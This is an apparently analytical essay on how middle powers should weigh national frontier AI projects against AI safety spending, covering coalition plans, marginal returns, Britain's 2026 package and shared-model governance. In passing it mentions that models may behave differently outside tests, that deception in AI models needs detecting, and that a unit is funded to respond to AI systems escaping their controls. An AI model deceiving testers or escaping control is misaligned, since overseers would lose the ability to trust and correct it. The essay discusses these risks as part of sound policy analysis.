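*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, which summarises a plan by the safety groups Conjecture and ControlAI, proposes that middle powers form a coalition to put pressure on the United States and China rather than wait for them to act. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and limit imports of their AI services. If a country continued dangerous research, members would escalate to sanctions and eventually to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence.

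The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population, so that no small group would face retaliation alone. The population condition would be harder for rich countries to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce well over 20% of the world's output but have only about 9% of its people, so they would need India or several other very populous countries to join.

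Leicht respects that the plan is open about how much force would be necessary, but he thinks governments could never accept it. He calls it an all-in strategy with "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". A member that had cut off trade with the United States could not easily repair the relationship if the plan failed. Washington could also offer a trade deal or access to the best American models to the first country that left the coalition, and each departure would weaken the remaining members' position. The 20% thresholds protect countries only while the coalition is forming. Heavy penalties for leaving might prevent later defections, but they would also make governments more reluctant to join.

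Forethought, a research organisation, suggests a less confrontational use of middle powers' leverage. It advises them not to develop frontier AI, because catching up with the United States seems very hard. It wants them instead to become valuable partners by building factories, robots and chips, and then to insist that any American superintelligence refuse to be used to crush them. Their inspectors would need to confirm that the refusal was built into the model and would still work in a crisis. AISI already struggles to tell whether today's models behave the same way outside a test.

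## Which use of an extra billion yields more?

A government usually has to decide how to allocate some remaining money, and rarely has to choose between a complete frontier programme and a complete safety programme. It therefore needs to know what the next billion dollars would achieve in each. Economists call this the marginal return, and it can differ greatly from the average. For example, a bridge that stops ten metres short of the far bank has cost nearly its full price, but it carries no traffic until the government spends the last few million to finish it.

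Let B be the budget for building a frontier model and p(B) the chance that the project succeeds. p(B) is close to zero when the budget is small, rises steeply once there is enough money for the chips, staff and experiments, and then levels off, because no amount of money guarantees success. Let V be the value of having the model, and v(B) the value of by-products such as trained engineers, which a country gets even if the project fails. Spending B is then worth p(B)V + v(B).

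Safety spending has no such threshold. One good tester can find a dangerous flaw, so the value u(S) of a safety budget S rises from the first million and flattens later. If a prime marks the extra value from one more dollar, the next dollar should go to safety as long as

u′(S) > p′(B)V + v′(B)

The condition only ranks two uses of money. If both return less than a dollar per dollar spent, the government should spend the money on something else or leave it with taxpayers.

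### One billion or five hundred billion?

The following example is illustrative. Its only published figure is the $500 billion that Leicht estimates for a coalition project. Suppose that a frontier model would be worth $2 trillion to the coalition, and that the first $1 billion raises the chance of getting one by 0.01 percentage points. That billion is worth

0.0001 × $2 trillion = $200 million

plus by-products. If the by-products were worth another $300 million, the country would get back 50 cents for each dollar, and safety spending would only have to do better than that.

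Now suppose that the full $500 billion gives a 30% chance of success. The expected return is 0.3 × $2 trillion, or $600 billion, which is $1.20 for each dollar spent. So a project can be a waste of money at $1 billion and a reasonable investment at $500 billion. A finance ministry that looked only at the next dollar would miss this, because the early dollars always look bad. It also has to compare the whole project with the best other use of the $500 billion.

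The last part of the budget can be worth far more than the first. If the final $100 billion raised the chance of success from 10% to 30%, each billion of it would add 0.2 percentage points, worth $4 billion, or twenty times the value of the first billion, excluding by-products.

Leicht also thinks governments should either pay for an attempt that could realistically reach the frontier or not start, and he complains that the European Commission repeatedly weakens ambitious plans. He is just as sceptical of a "fast-follower", a developer that stays a steady few months behind the leaders. If Washington withheld the best models, a follower could no longer study them or train on their answers. Otherwise, the country could save money by buying the American models. He accepts that followers slightly weaken American developers' bargaining position and let companies train models on private data, and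 he would encourage such developers through ordinary economic policy.

His dilemma leaves out the cases in between. For example, if Washington withheld only a few dangerous models, a decent domestic model could meet many needs. But an open-weight model could often meet the same needs for free.

Full commitment is especially hard for a coalition. Leicht sees the EU, Canada and Australia as the most likely founders and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, partly because they need American security guarantees. Washington would also have good reason to buy off individual members. In the example above, losing the last $100 billion would cut the chance of success from 30% to 10%. To limit this risk, Leicht wants members to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, in a form they could not take back if they left.

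This would protect the project from defectors but also make a failing project harder to stop. Leicht expects a rudimentary model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first computing clusters opening. If that model were two years behind, the members would want to keep the money they had not yet spent.

### Where the $2 trillion comes from

If the model is mainly insurance against losing access to foreign ones, then

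V = chance of a long cut-off × loss it would cause × share of the loss that substitutes cannot prevent

With a 20% chance of a $10 trillion loss and no useful substitutes, the expected loss is 0.2 × $10 trillion × 1, or $2 trillion. The assumed $10 trillion loss is about two-fifths of a year's output in the EU, Canada and Australia together. The table keeps that loss fixed and changes only how much substitutes help.

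| Share of the loss that substitutes prevent | V | Value of the first $1 billion, before by-products | Value of the full $500 billion effort, before by-products |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 trillion | $200 million | $600 billion |
| 50% | $1 trillion | $100 million | $300 billion |
| 80% | $400 billion | $40 million | $120 billion |

In the bottom row, the project would cost more than the model was worth even if it were certain to succeed. With a 30% chance of success, the project breaks even only if V is at least $1.67 trillion. It would be a bad investment if substitutes prevented just over a sixth of the loss. Open-weight models would probably prevent much more than that in ordinary office work, though perhaps not in finding unknown software flaws.

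The calculation also leaves out the risk that Washington would withhold chips along with models. If that risk cut the project's chance of success to 15%, the full effort would be worth $300 billion even with no substitutes.

On the other hand, the calculation ignores what the governments could earn by selling the model or their shares in the company that made it. If substitutes prevented 80% of the loss, a successful project would need about $1.27 trillion of such benefits to break even. A company worth that much would be among the most valuable in the world, which is a lot to expect of one that starts on subsidies.

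A much cheaper way to reach the frontier would make a larger difference. If $50 billion bought the same 30% chance, the project would be worth more than twice its cost even in the bottom row. People who hope that new methods will replace scale are arguing that the threshold is lower, which is probably the most promising argument for building. It supports funding research into cheaper methods before ordering 3 million chips.

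### Who pays for safety that everyone can use?

A different weakness of safety research is that a country can benefit from it without paying for it. If researchers in Toronto publish a better way to detect deception in AI models, developers and testers in Seoul can use it the same day. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) compares AI safety to a stable climate or the eradication of a disease. These are public goods, meaning that nobody can be excluded from their benefits and one country's benefit leaves no less for the others. Each government is therefore tempted to let the others pay, and together they spend too little.

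Suppose that $1 billion of research brings the world $10 billion in benefits. Britain produces about 3% of the world's output, and if it received 3% of the benefits, it would get back $300 million. The research would be an excellent investment for the world and a poor one for the British Treasury, which would break even only if the worldwide benefits reached about $33 billion. (The $200 million from the first billion of model-building would also be shared, but only among the coalition's members.)

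The owners of a frontier model can refuse to share it. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "club good" for something that many can use at once but that its owners can keep from outsiders, such as a satellite network. For a government that cares only about its own citizens, being able to exclude others is an advantage of building.

Governments can reduce the problem by sharing the cost. AISI's Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems reliably act as people intend. According to AISI, it has £27 million from several governments, companies and charities, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested a larger joint project with its own computing power and access to leading models. The project would publish its safety findings but license its commercially valuable inventions cheaply to member states, which would give countries a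 reason to join.

Developers could also help pay for safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses making them buy insurance against the harm their models cause. If they had to buy it from a mutual insurer that they owned together, they would in effect be funding joint safety research. The paper predicts that the shortage of research will be worst in exploratory work, where the costs come early and competitors share the results. This can help public funders choose projects, because a grant adds nothing if it pays for work that OpenAI would have done anyway.

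Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety research also makes models more capable, so a government that shares it freely may help the developers it is worried about. Sharing such work only within a small group of countries would limit that risk and give each country more reason to contribute.

### Where the experts run out

A billion dollars would fund about eleven institutes of AISI's size for a year, which together would need more than 1,100 technical staff. The EU has struggled to fill one evaluation unit. If several governments tried to hire that many people at once, much of the money would go on higher pay for people who already work on AI safety. Training new researchers would help, but it takes years.

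The Alignment Project gives a rough idea of where returns might start to fall. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101 for full applications. It then made 60 grants to projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The largest grant was £1 million, so funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost at most £41 million, or about $55 million. A billion dollars would have paid for about 740 grants of £1 million, nearly enough to fund every applicant, including those with weak ideas.

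So the next $50 million might do a lot of good, but the last $500 million of an extra billion probably wouldn't. This evidence comes from only one competition, and good researchers may not have applied because the fund was small. Still, funding has been less steady than demand. The February announcement promised a second round, but AISI later said in *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

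Defences at home can absorb far more money. If a Welsh hospital replaces its old computers, the benefit goes mostly to Welsh patients, so the Treasury has no reason to wait for Canada to pay. Repairs to shared open-source software are an exception, because they protect users everywhere. The work needs ordinary IT staff more than AI researchers. Officials can measure some of the results, such as how many unsupported machines are still in use and how long staff take to install a security update.

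Spending on home defences won't necessarily pay for itself, though. The WannaCry attack did about £90 million of damage in Britain, so an extra billion dollars would have to prevent about eight attacks of that size to recover its cost. That seems achievable if AI makes serious attacks much more common, but less so otherwise. The returns will also fall once the most vulnerable systems have been replaced.

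A single government with an extra billion would probably do best to spend some tens of millions on exploratory research and testing, and most of the rest on defences at home. Spending the whole billion on safety research would be a similar mistake to spending it all on a frontier project, where it would cover only the first 0.2% of the cost.

### What is a tiny reduction in risk worth?

Free-riding matters less if the danger is large enough. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. If the danger would arrive within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile, even if policymakers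 gave no weight to future generations. As a precedent, Jones cites the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

At the same value of life, $1 billion of safety spending would pay for itself for Britain, counting only the benefit to its 69 million people, if it reduced each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by about one and a half in a million. On these figures, Britain could easily be what Blomquist and colleagues call a "privileged group", a state that gains enough from a public good to pay for it whatever others do.

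In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general. They think a democracy shouldn't rely on longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the effects of their choices on the far future, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

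Nobody knows whether $1 billion would reduce the risk by one and a half in a million, by a thousand times as much, or not at all, and Jones's results depend on how effective the spending is. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, praised an earlier version of Jones's paper for tackling an important question despite "huge uncertainty" about its parameters. A method that multiplies an enormous loss by a tiny, unmeasured probability can justify almost any budget. It is good evidence that governments should take the danger seriously, but they can't use it to decide which grant to approve.

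It also applies to building. The EU, Canada and Australia have about 520 million people. If their frontier project intensified the AI race and raised each person's risk of death by one in 10,000, the loss would be about $520 billion at Jones's value, which would cancel most of the $600 billion benefit in the most favourable row of the table. If a careful public developer reduced the risk by the same amount, the benefit would nearly double. Either change in risk would be far too small to measure, but it could matter as much as the full cost of the chips.

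### Comparative advantage and the reply from POSCO

Sceptics of national models often appeal to comparative advantage, the idea that a country should specialise in what it can produce while giving up the least of other things. Imagine that in a year ten American engineers can make ten improvements to a frontier model or ten good safety tests, while ten British engineers can make one improvement or five tests. The Americans are better at both, but they give up one improvement for each test they make, while the British give up only a fifth of one. Britain should therefore concentrate on tests, provided that the Americans will share their models.

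The standard reply is that a country can change its comparative advantage, as South Korea did with the steelmaker POSCO. The World Bank had advised Korea to move from iron and steel towards machinery. By 1985, according to Features and Targets, POSCO was making steel more cheaply than Japan's Nippon Steel, and in 1986 it agreed to help modernise one of US Steel's American plants. In a 1991 retrospective, the bank admitted that it had not expected Korea to succeed in changing its comparative advantage. The engineers' productivity in the example above could change too, because British engineers who spent years building models would get better at it.

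*Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) offers evidence beyond one company. It compares the six heavy industries, including steel, that Korea's government supported between 1973 and 1979 with other manufacturing industries, before and after the drive began. Output in the supported industries grew by more than 100% relative to the others, and labour productivity was more than 15% higher. The supported industries did not take investment away from the rest, and some of the export gains appeared only after the drive ended. Industries that bought more from the supported ones also grew faster, which is what advocates of national models hope will happen to companies that build on those models.

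The motive was similar too. In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would stop giving its Asian allies direct military support, and in 1971 it withdrew 24,000 troops from South Korea. The Korean government wanted heavy industry because it could no longer count on American protection. Some European governments felt much the same about Fable 5. Korea's response worked even though foreign lenders thought it made no economic sense.

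The analogy is weaker for how Korea learned to make steel. Three Japanese steelmakers supplied the technology for POSCO's first works, and $73.7 million came from Japanese funds agreed when the two countries restored relations, according to *韓国鉄鋼業の産業再編*. Two of the three merged in 1970 to form Nippon Steel, so the world's leading producer helped train the company that later undercut it. By contrast, Anthropic restricts the use of its best models for developing competing ones.

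POSCO could also grow in stages. It opened a rolling mill in 1972, then completed the first stage of its works in 1973 and the second in 1976, and it could sell steel and learn from its mistakes between stages. A shipyard will buy steel from a modest steelworks if the price is right, but a modest AI model has to compete with better ones that anyone can download for free. POSCO therefore didn't face the kind of threshold that makes the first billion spent on a frontier project so unproductive.

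The argument that countries can acquire new strengths applies to safety as much as to models. Britain built AISI from almost nothing in three years, and the institute is a better example of an acquired advantage in AI than any national model so far.

### The steelworks that nobody cites

POSCO is only one case, and Lane's wider evidence has gaps. He doesn't measure what Korea's drive cost or whether it made the country better off overall, and he thinks success probably depends on capable officials and suitable political incentives. In the *Online Appendix for Manufacturing Revolutions*, he reports that between 1972 and 1986 the average country had a comparative advantage in only 7.8% of the heavy-industry products Korea targeted, and that Korea did significantly better than countries with similar incomes. He also cites research suggesting that heavy-industry policies in Egypt, India and Turkey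 may have made machinery and materials more expensive for the companies that needed them.

Economists disagree about how much industrial policy contributed even to the successes. *Is There a Case for Industrial Policy?* (Pack and Saggi, 2006) concluded that governments had played only a limited role in several recent ones. *The Return of the Policy That Shall Not Be Named* (Cherif and Hasanov, 2019), an International Monetary Fund working paper, objects that too many people ignore Asia's successes or insist that nobody can repeat them. Lane's results favour Cherif and Hasanov on Korea, but they don't show whether Canada or Germany would repeat Korea's success.

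Failures are easy to find. The Lowy Institute's *Interview How Asia Works Part II* cites Malaysia's national car brand, Proton, and Indonesia's aircraft maker, IPTN, as cautionary tales. A commentary from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney warned Australia that governments may have to prop up AI companies for years, as they do steel companies. It added that there could be too many models if many countries build them, and that a newer technology could replace them all. Each extra national model also makes the others less valuable because it is a possible substitute for them.

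Nigeria's Ajaokuta steelworks is the closest counterpart to POSCO. The Nigerian government signed a $2 billion contract with an experienced Soviet contractor in 1979 and started several other steel projects at about the same time. It did not have enough money or skilled staff for all of them, and by the end of 1983 it had stopped paying its contractors. Later governments revived the project and abandoned it again. By 2019 Nigeria had spent about $6 billion, and 3,000 people worked at the site to keep it from deteriorating, but it made no steel. Its managers described the plant as 95.6% complete, measured by weight of materials installed. Getting it to produce steel would have cost another $1.45 billion, for equipment that was probably already obsolete.

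## Can a government do both, or something else?

A government that both builds AI models and funds AI safety could spread itself too thinly, as Nigeria did with steel, but Britain does both without obvious trouble. It can do this because none of the money is for a frontier model.

### Britain's October 2026 package

John Healey, the chancellor, announced the package on 24 October 2026, four days before his first Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the spending on security:

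- £165 million for biosecurity. Of this, £100 million pays for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments.
- £120 million more for AISI.
- £130 million for cyber defence. A National Cyber Shield that uses AI agents gets £60 million, and a centre that will search critical infrastructure for weaknesses gets £70 million.

Healey also added £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests directly in British AI companies. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) lists another £60 million for buying research and development and £18 million for a chip-design academy. By the time Healey's predecessor, Rachel Reeves, described such spending in her speech, the Sovereign AI Unit had made three equity investments and helped six companies with computing.

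The Budget took the total above £700 million. In *Budget 2026*, Koopman (2026) reports that the Budget added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that escape their intended controls, and £24 million for cyber security in hospitals, schools and other public services.

The four security programmes announced on 24 October total £415 million, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The three items for British companies and chips total £138 million, so Britain put £3 into safety for every £1 it put into building. The 2025 Spending Review had favoured building. It gave AISI £240 million and the new Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and Pinsent Masons records up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh.

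Canada and India lean much further towards building. In April 2024, Canada announced C$2 billion for AI computing and C$50 million for its safety institute. A month earlier, India's cabinet allocated about 65 billion rupees of the IndiaAI Mission's budget to computing and Indian models, and about 200 million to "safe and trusted" AI.

| Spending plan | Safety | Building | Building money per unit of safety money |
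|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, October 2026 | £415 million | £138 million | 0.3 |
| Britain, 2025 Spending Review | £240 million | £1.25 billion | 5 |
| Canada, April 2024 | C$50 million | C$2 billion | 40 |
| India, March 2024 | 0.2 billion rupees | 65 billion rupees | About 320 |

These ratios depend heavily on what counts as building. Most of the building money in the last three rows is for computing, which safety researchers can also use. Britain's safety figure for October includes vaccines and ordinary network defence, and comparing only AISI with the Sovereign AI Fund gives a ratio of two to one. Canada has since backed LawZero as well. If it paid the whole C$300 million without Germany, its ratio would fall from 40 to about 6. India's imbalance would remain under any reasonable definition.

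The British figures don't show that a country can afford both a frontier model and a good safety institute. The £138 million would rent the chips for about one training run of 10²⁶ operations, but Healey is spending it on shares, purchases and training courses.

### People, chips and political attention

Safety work and model-building compete most directly for people. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says the government wants the lab to attract leading technical talent from industry and universities, as AISI does. The start-ups in the Sovereign AI Fund will try to hire many of the same people. The Spending Review included £48 million to fund PhD students, but a doctorate takes three or four years. Until those students graduate, new programmes will mostly move experts from one employer to another, although experience of training models is also useful for testing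 them.

A government can train a small model on the same computer its safety researchers use, but training a frontier model would crowd them out. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, they could finish a training run the size of Apertus's in about five weeks. A frontier run of 10²⁶ operations would fill the machine for nearly 18 months, and AISI could not use its priority access without interrupting the run.

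British safety work also depends on American developers. OpenAI has promised the AI Biosecurity Lab £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits and technical support. Together they could supply two-thirds of the lab's £300 million. The lab could lose much of that support if Washington repeated its June ban. Relying on it also gives ministers a reason to stay on good terms with two companies that AISI tests and Parliament may want to regulate.

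Political attention tends to follow the latest crisis. Healey announced the package at the end of a week when flaws in PHP, software that runs many websites, forced European governments to take sites offline. Stan reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had just told the BBC about 500 flaws in parts of the public sector that nobody knew of until AI tools found them. If Britain had lost access to American models that week, Healey might have found more money for British ones.

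Some British companies think he should have done so anyway. UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 AI businesses, warned him that Britain could become a "vassal state" (Koopman, 2026, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*). Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, welcomed the separate funds but complained that nothing joined them together. UKAI's members would gain from a bigger sovereign AI budget, but the complaint is fair, because a collection of investments and prizes doesn't settle which model the NHS would run if it lost access to Claude.

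### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, argue that the right plan depends partly on how AI develops. They define four scenarios based on the speed of frontier progress and the frontier premium.

They call the combination of fast progress and a large premium "Chokepoint World". In it, one company or a small group has systems that others can't easily copy, and the United States has a reason to restrict access and the power to do it. A middle power's best hope may then be to control something in the AI supply chain that American developers need.

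The table matches their other three names to the remaining combinations and gives a strategy for each, based on the two variables. The last two columns show what each combination implies for safety spending and a national frontier model.

| Scenario | Progress | Premium | Strategy | Safety spending | National frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Control something American developers need | Vital for defence, though testers may lose access | Very valuable but very hard to keep up |
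| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Bargain for a place in the top tier | Trusted testers may help to win access | Easiest to justify, because a coalition might catch up |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Put AI to work quickly and help people through the disruption | Urgent, because dangerous abilities soon reach everyone | Little use while others give away similar models |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Adopt AI well and adapt open-weight models | Useful, and regulators have time to keep pace | Little use |

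The case for building is stronger under Tiered Access than in Chokepoint World. The best models would still be hard to replace, but a new project would not be far behind the frontier when its data centres opened.

The variables are not independent, as Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge. If free models always trailed the best ones by four months, faster progress would widen the gap in ability. The gap would be 2 points on Epoch AI's index if the frontier rose 6 points a year, and 8 points if it rose 24. Faster progress could therefore increase the premium even if open-weight developers kept up as well as they do now.

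A country can also be in two scenarios at once, because the premium is higher for defending a network than for office work.

Winter-Levy and colleagues think that leverage over the supply chain is useful in almost every scenario, and most useful where AI threatens middle powers most. Where the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to keep their options open, gather information and hedge against the most dangerous outcomes. They warn against waiting for certainty, citing Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s and China's in electric-vehicle infrastructure in the 2010s. They chose both examples with hindsight, so these show how much a good investment can achieve but not how to recognise one in advance.

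A safety institute is a cheap way to gather the information they recommend. AISI's tests track how quickly the best models are improving, and its comparison of Kimi K3 with closed American models in effect measured the frontier premium in hacking.

### Faster adoption

Leicht and Ball would put most of the effort into using AI well, and the UK government aims for the fastest adoption in the G7. Koopman reports that the Treasury cites OECD estimates of AI's potential benefit to Britain, which could be an extra 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of productivity growth a year over the next decade. Compounded over ten years, that would make productivity 4% to 14% higher. Britain produces about £3 trillion a year, so each extra 1% of output is worth about £30 billion a year.

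Much AI adoption would happen without public money, because a company that saves time with AI keeps the benefit. The government can do more where it is the customer. The UK government has a £100 million procurement scheme that pays British start-ups to work on problems such as NHS waiting lists and cyber security. The scheme supports both adoption and domestic companies, but these aims will sometimes conflict. A hospital that has to buy from a British start-up may get a worse product than one that can buy from anyone.

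Adopting foreign AI also makes losing access to it more harmful. Abecassis and colleagues describe a dilemma in which countries that rely on foreign AI give its owners power over them, and countries that hold back fall behind. They recommend that countries build their own AI, but a ministry could reduce its dependency for much less money by testing a replacement whenever it adopts a foreign model for an essential service.

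### Trading data centres for access

Countries with land and electricity can offer to host American developers' data centres in return for guaranteed access to models. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) estimates that Britain needs 6 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030, partly for secure access to models within the country. That is about as much power as Leicht's entire coalition project would use. Strategic data centres can get extra government help if they cover the energy costs they create, invest locally and meet standards on jobs and the environment.

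Hosting a data centre doesn't by itself give a government the right to use the models inside. A site in Wales can run Claude only while Anthropic supplies it, and the US government can order Anthropic to stop. Access to chips on British soil is easier to secure. On Leicht's figures, 6 gigawatts would power about 3 million chips. If contracts reserved 1% of them for public use in an emergency, Britain would have 30,000, enough for more than 450 installations of Kimi K3 at the size its developer recommends. British courts could enforce such a contract against a company with buildings in Britain much more easily than an American promise of access to Fable.

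The data centre sites have to exist first, and Koopman (2026) reports in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* that projects are getting stuck in planning. Forethought suggests a wider bargain in which allies would help the United States compete with China in exchange for continued access to frontier AI, but it admits that making sure they get that access is the hard part.

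### Positions in the chip supply chain

The Netherlands has the best-known chokepoint. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and American AI developers cannot quickly replace it. South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips use.

Companies took decades to build these positions, and Britain's spending is small by comparison. Besides the £18 million academy, the UK government plans to spend £120 million helping companies develop new chips and £250 million buying specialised ones. These programmes may produce good businesses, but a chip gives a country leverage only if customers have no acceptable substitute, which is seldom true of a promising design when it is new.

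Leverage is also hard to use. If the Dutch government blocked exports of ASML's machines, ASML would lose much of its income, and the US government could withhold the American parts they contain. A threat to block exports is more believable when the demand is modest, such as a month's notice before any cut-off. A government can't keep making the same threat for different purposes, such as getting chips one year and access to models the next.

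*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, recommends four approaches, including specialising in part of the supply chain and aligning with one of the AI superpowers. These two might conflict if a country tried both. For example, South Korea would find it hard to threaten the United States over memory chips while American troops help to defend it.

### The Tony Blair Institute's open-source lab

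The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) argues that building a British rival to ChatGPT would be a mistake, because Britain can't match the scale and capital of the United States or China. It proposes a national lab that would adapt open models for fields such as health and science, and build tools that government departments could share. The lab would also prepare useful public data and maintain open-source software that others rely on. It would grow out of the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a team of government engineers, and would ideally report to the AI minister or the chief AI officer in Downing Street.

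This plan is sensible and fairly modest. October's emergency over PHP, which is open-source, strengthens the argument for maintaining shared software. The lab's engineers could also look after the stored models a government would need if it were cut off.

The commentary includes no budget, however, and its £46.5 billion figure for open source's value to Britain in 2020 covers all open-source software, most of which has little to do with AI models. The lab would also depend on other developers continuing to publish good models. The institute accepts that open models are unlikely ever to overtake the best closed ones, but argues that people will still need tools made for particular jobs. That argument is convincing for an astronomer sorting telescope data, but less so for a power company whose attackers have a better model.

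The institute has commercial ties to the AI industry. One of its largest donors is the foundation of Larry Ellison, who co-founded Oracle, which rents computing power to AI developers including OpenAI. Oracle would gain from more data centres and faster AI adoption, both of which the institute supports. Oracle has no obvious interest in an open-source lab, so the donations are a better reason to check the institute's advice on data centres than to dismiss this proposal.

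### Who would own a shared model?

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes the common argument that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but that a group can keep some freedom of choice. Sharing suits training especially well because the cost of making a model doesn't depend on how many people use it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's website, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Members could split the cost of training, and each could then run as much inference as it needs. The article is a shorter version of the Oxford blueprint and gives its writers' views rather than the OECD's, so it isn't independent support for the plan.

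Governments would save a lot by sharing the cost. Leicht's project would cost about $125 billion a year, and the EU, Canada and Australia together produce roughly $25 trillion a year. If they split the cost in proportion to output, each would pay 0.5% of its output, or about $11.5 billion a year for Canada. Paying for the project alone would take more than 5% of Canada's output, far more than it spends on defence.

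| | Oxford blueprint | Leicht |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Countries with strong AI skills but too little scale, with looser partners around them | Probably the EU, Canada and Australia first |
| Ownership | Members oversee appointed managers, and founders settle the rest | A company owned by the governments, like the early Airbus |
| Sites | A few core centres, fewer than the number of members | Data centres wherever members have power and land |
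| Protection against defection | No specific mechanism | Members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start |

Abecassis and colleagues compare four ways for a middle power to get frontier AI: buying closed models, using open ones, backing a national champion, or joining a partnership. They find that only the partnership would be competitive, sovereign and affordable. But they mostly judge the alternatives by how they perform now and the partnership by what it could achieve, which makes their own proposal look better than it should.

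The OECD article adds that governments could join without handing over sensitive data. Computing centres in Bristol and France are working on federated learning, in which each centre trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. This could make it easier to use medical records from several countries. Federated learning wouldn't remove the need for a few very large sites, and according to the blueprint, concentrated computing will probably keep some performance advantage.

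Members would also have to agree on who controls the finished model. The blueprint lets the founders choose between licensing it, running it centrally and publishing it. If they published it, countries that had paid nothing would get it too. If they ran it in one country, the host could switch it off, and Canada might end up depending on Paris instead of Washington. Giving every member a copy would solve that problem but create many more opportunities for theft. Keeping working copies in two or three countries, under joint control, looks like the least bad option.

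### Keeping members in

Leicht's early commitments would make it harder for Washington to buy off a member. Suppose again that a successful model is worth $2 trillion and that the project has a 30% chance of success. Canada contributes 9.2% of the money and expects the same share of the benefit, so its membership is worth

0.3 × 0.092 × $2 trillion ≈ $55 billion

Canada's full contribution is $46 billion. If it pays in four equal instalments, it still owes $34.5 billion after the first year, so it would lose only about $21 billion net by leaving. An American offer worth more than that would give it a reason to leave. If Canada had instead paid 80% at the start, it would owe only $9 billion, and the United States would have to offer more than $46 billion.

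This works only if a country that leaves loses access to the model. It also assumes that Canadian ministers still believe in a 30% chance of success. If poor early results lowered their estimate to 5%, membership would be worth about $9 billion, and even a small offer might be enough to persuade Canada to leave.

Airbus survived when Britain, a founding member, withdrew in 1969, less than two years after agreeing to take part. West Germany increased its share to keep the project going, and the British company Hawker Siddeley stayed and made the wings. An AI coalition could likewise let companies and researchers stay if their government left, though it would have much less time to replace the lost money.

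### A large bloc, a rich technical state and a small state

The EU is the only middle power large enough to seriously consider a frontier project. It can also regulate foreign developers in a way smaller countries can't, so a staff shortage in its AI Office wastes this advantage. It doesn't have to decide on the $500 billion immediately. European officials could negotiate membership, ownership and exit terms with Canada and Australia now, for little more than the cost of diplomats and lawyers. They could also fund research into cheaper training methods, and commit to the full project only if that research succeeded or American restrictions became much worse.

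Britain, Canada and South Korea have enough specialists to test models, adapt them and run stored copies, but not enough money to sustain a frontier developer alone. Their budgets should reflect their different strengths, since Britain has AISI, Canada has LawZero and South Korea has memory chips. They could achieve more by relying on each other for some of this work. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help organise such cooperation.

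A small state can't copy even the cheaper parts of these plans. For a country that produces $50 billion a year, a programme the size of South Korea's first model competition would cost 0.8% of output. Such a country would do better to share a computing centre and a stored model with its neighbours, and to send two or three engineers to AISI or the EU's AI Office. At home, it could pay for tests in its own language, which larger countries are unlikely to write, and for repairs to its hospitals' computers.
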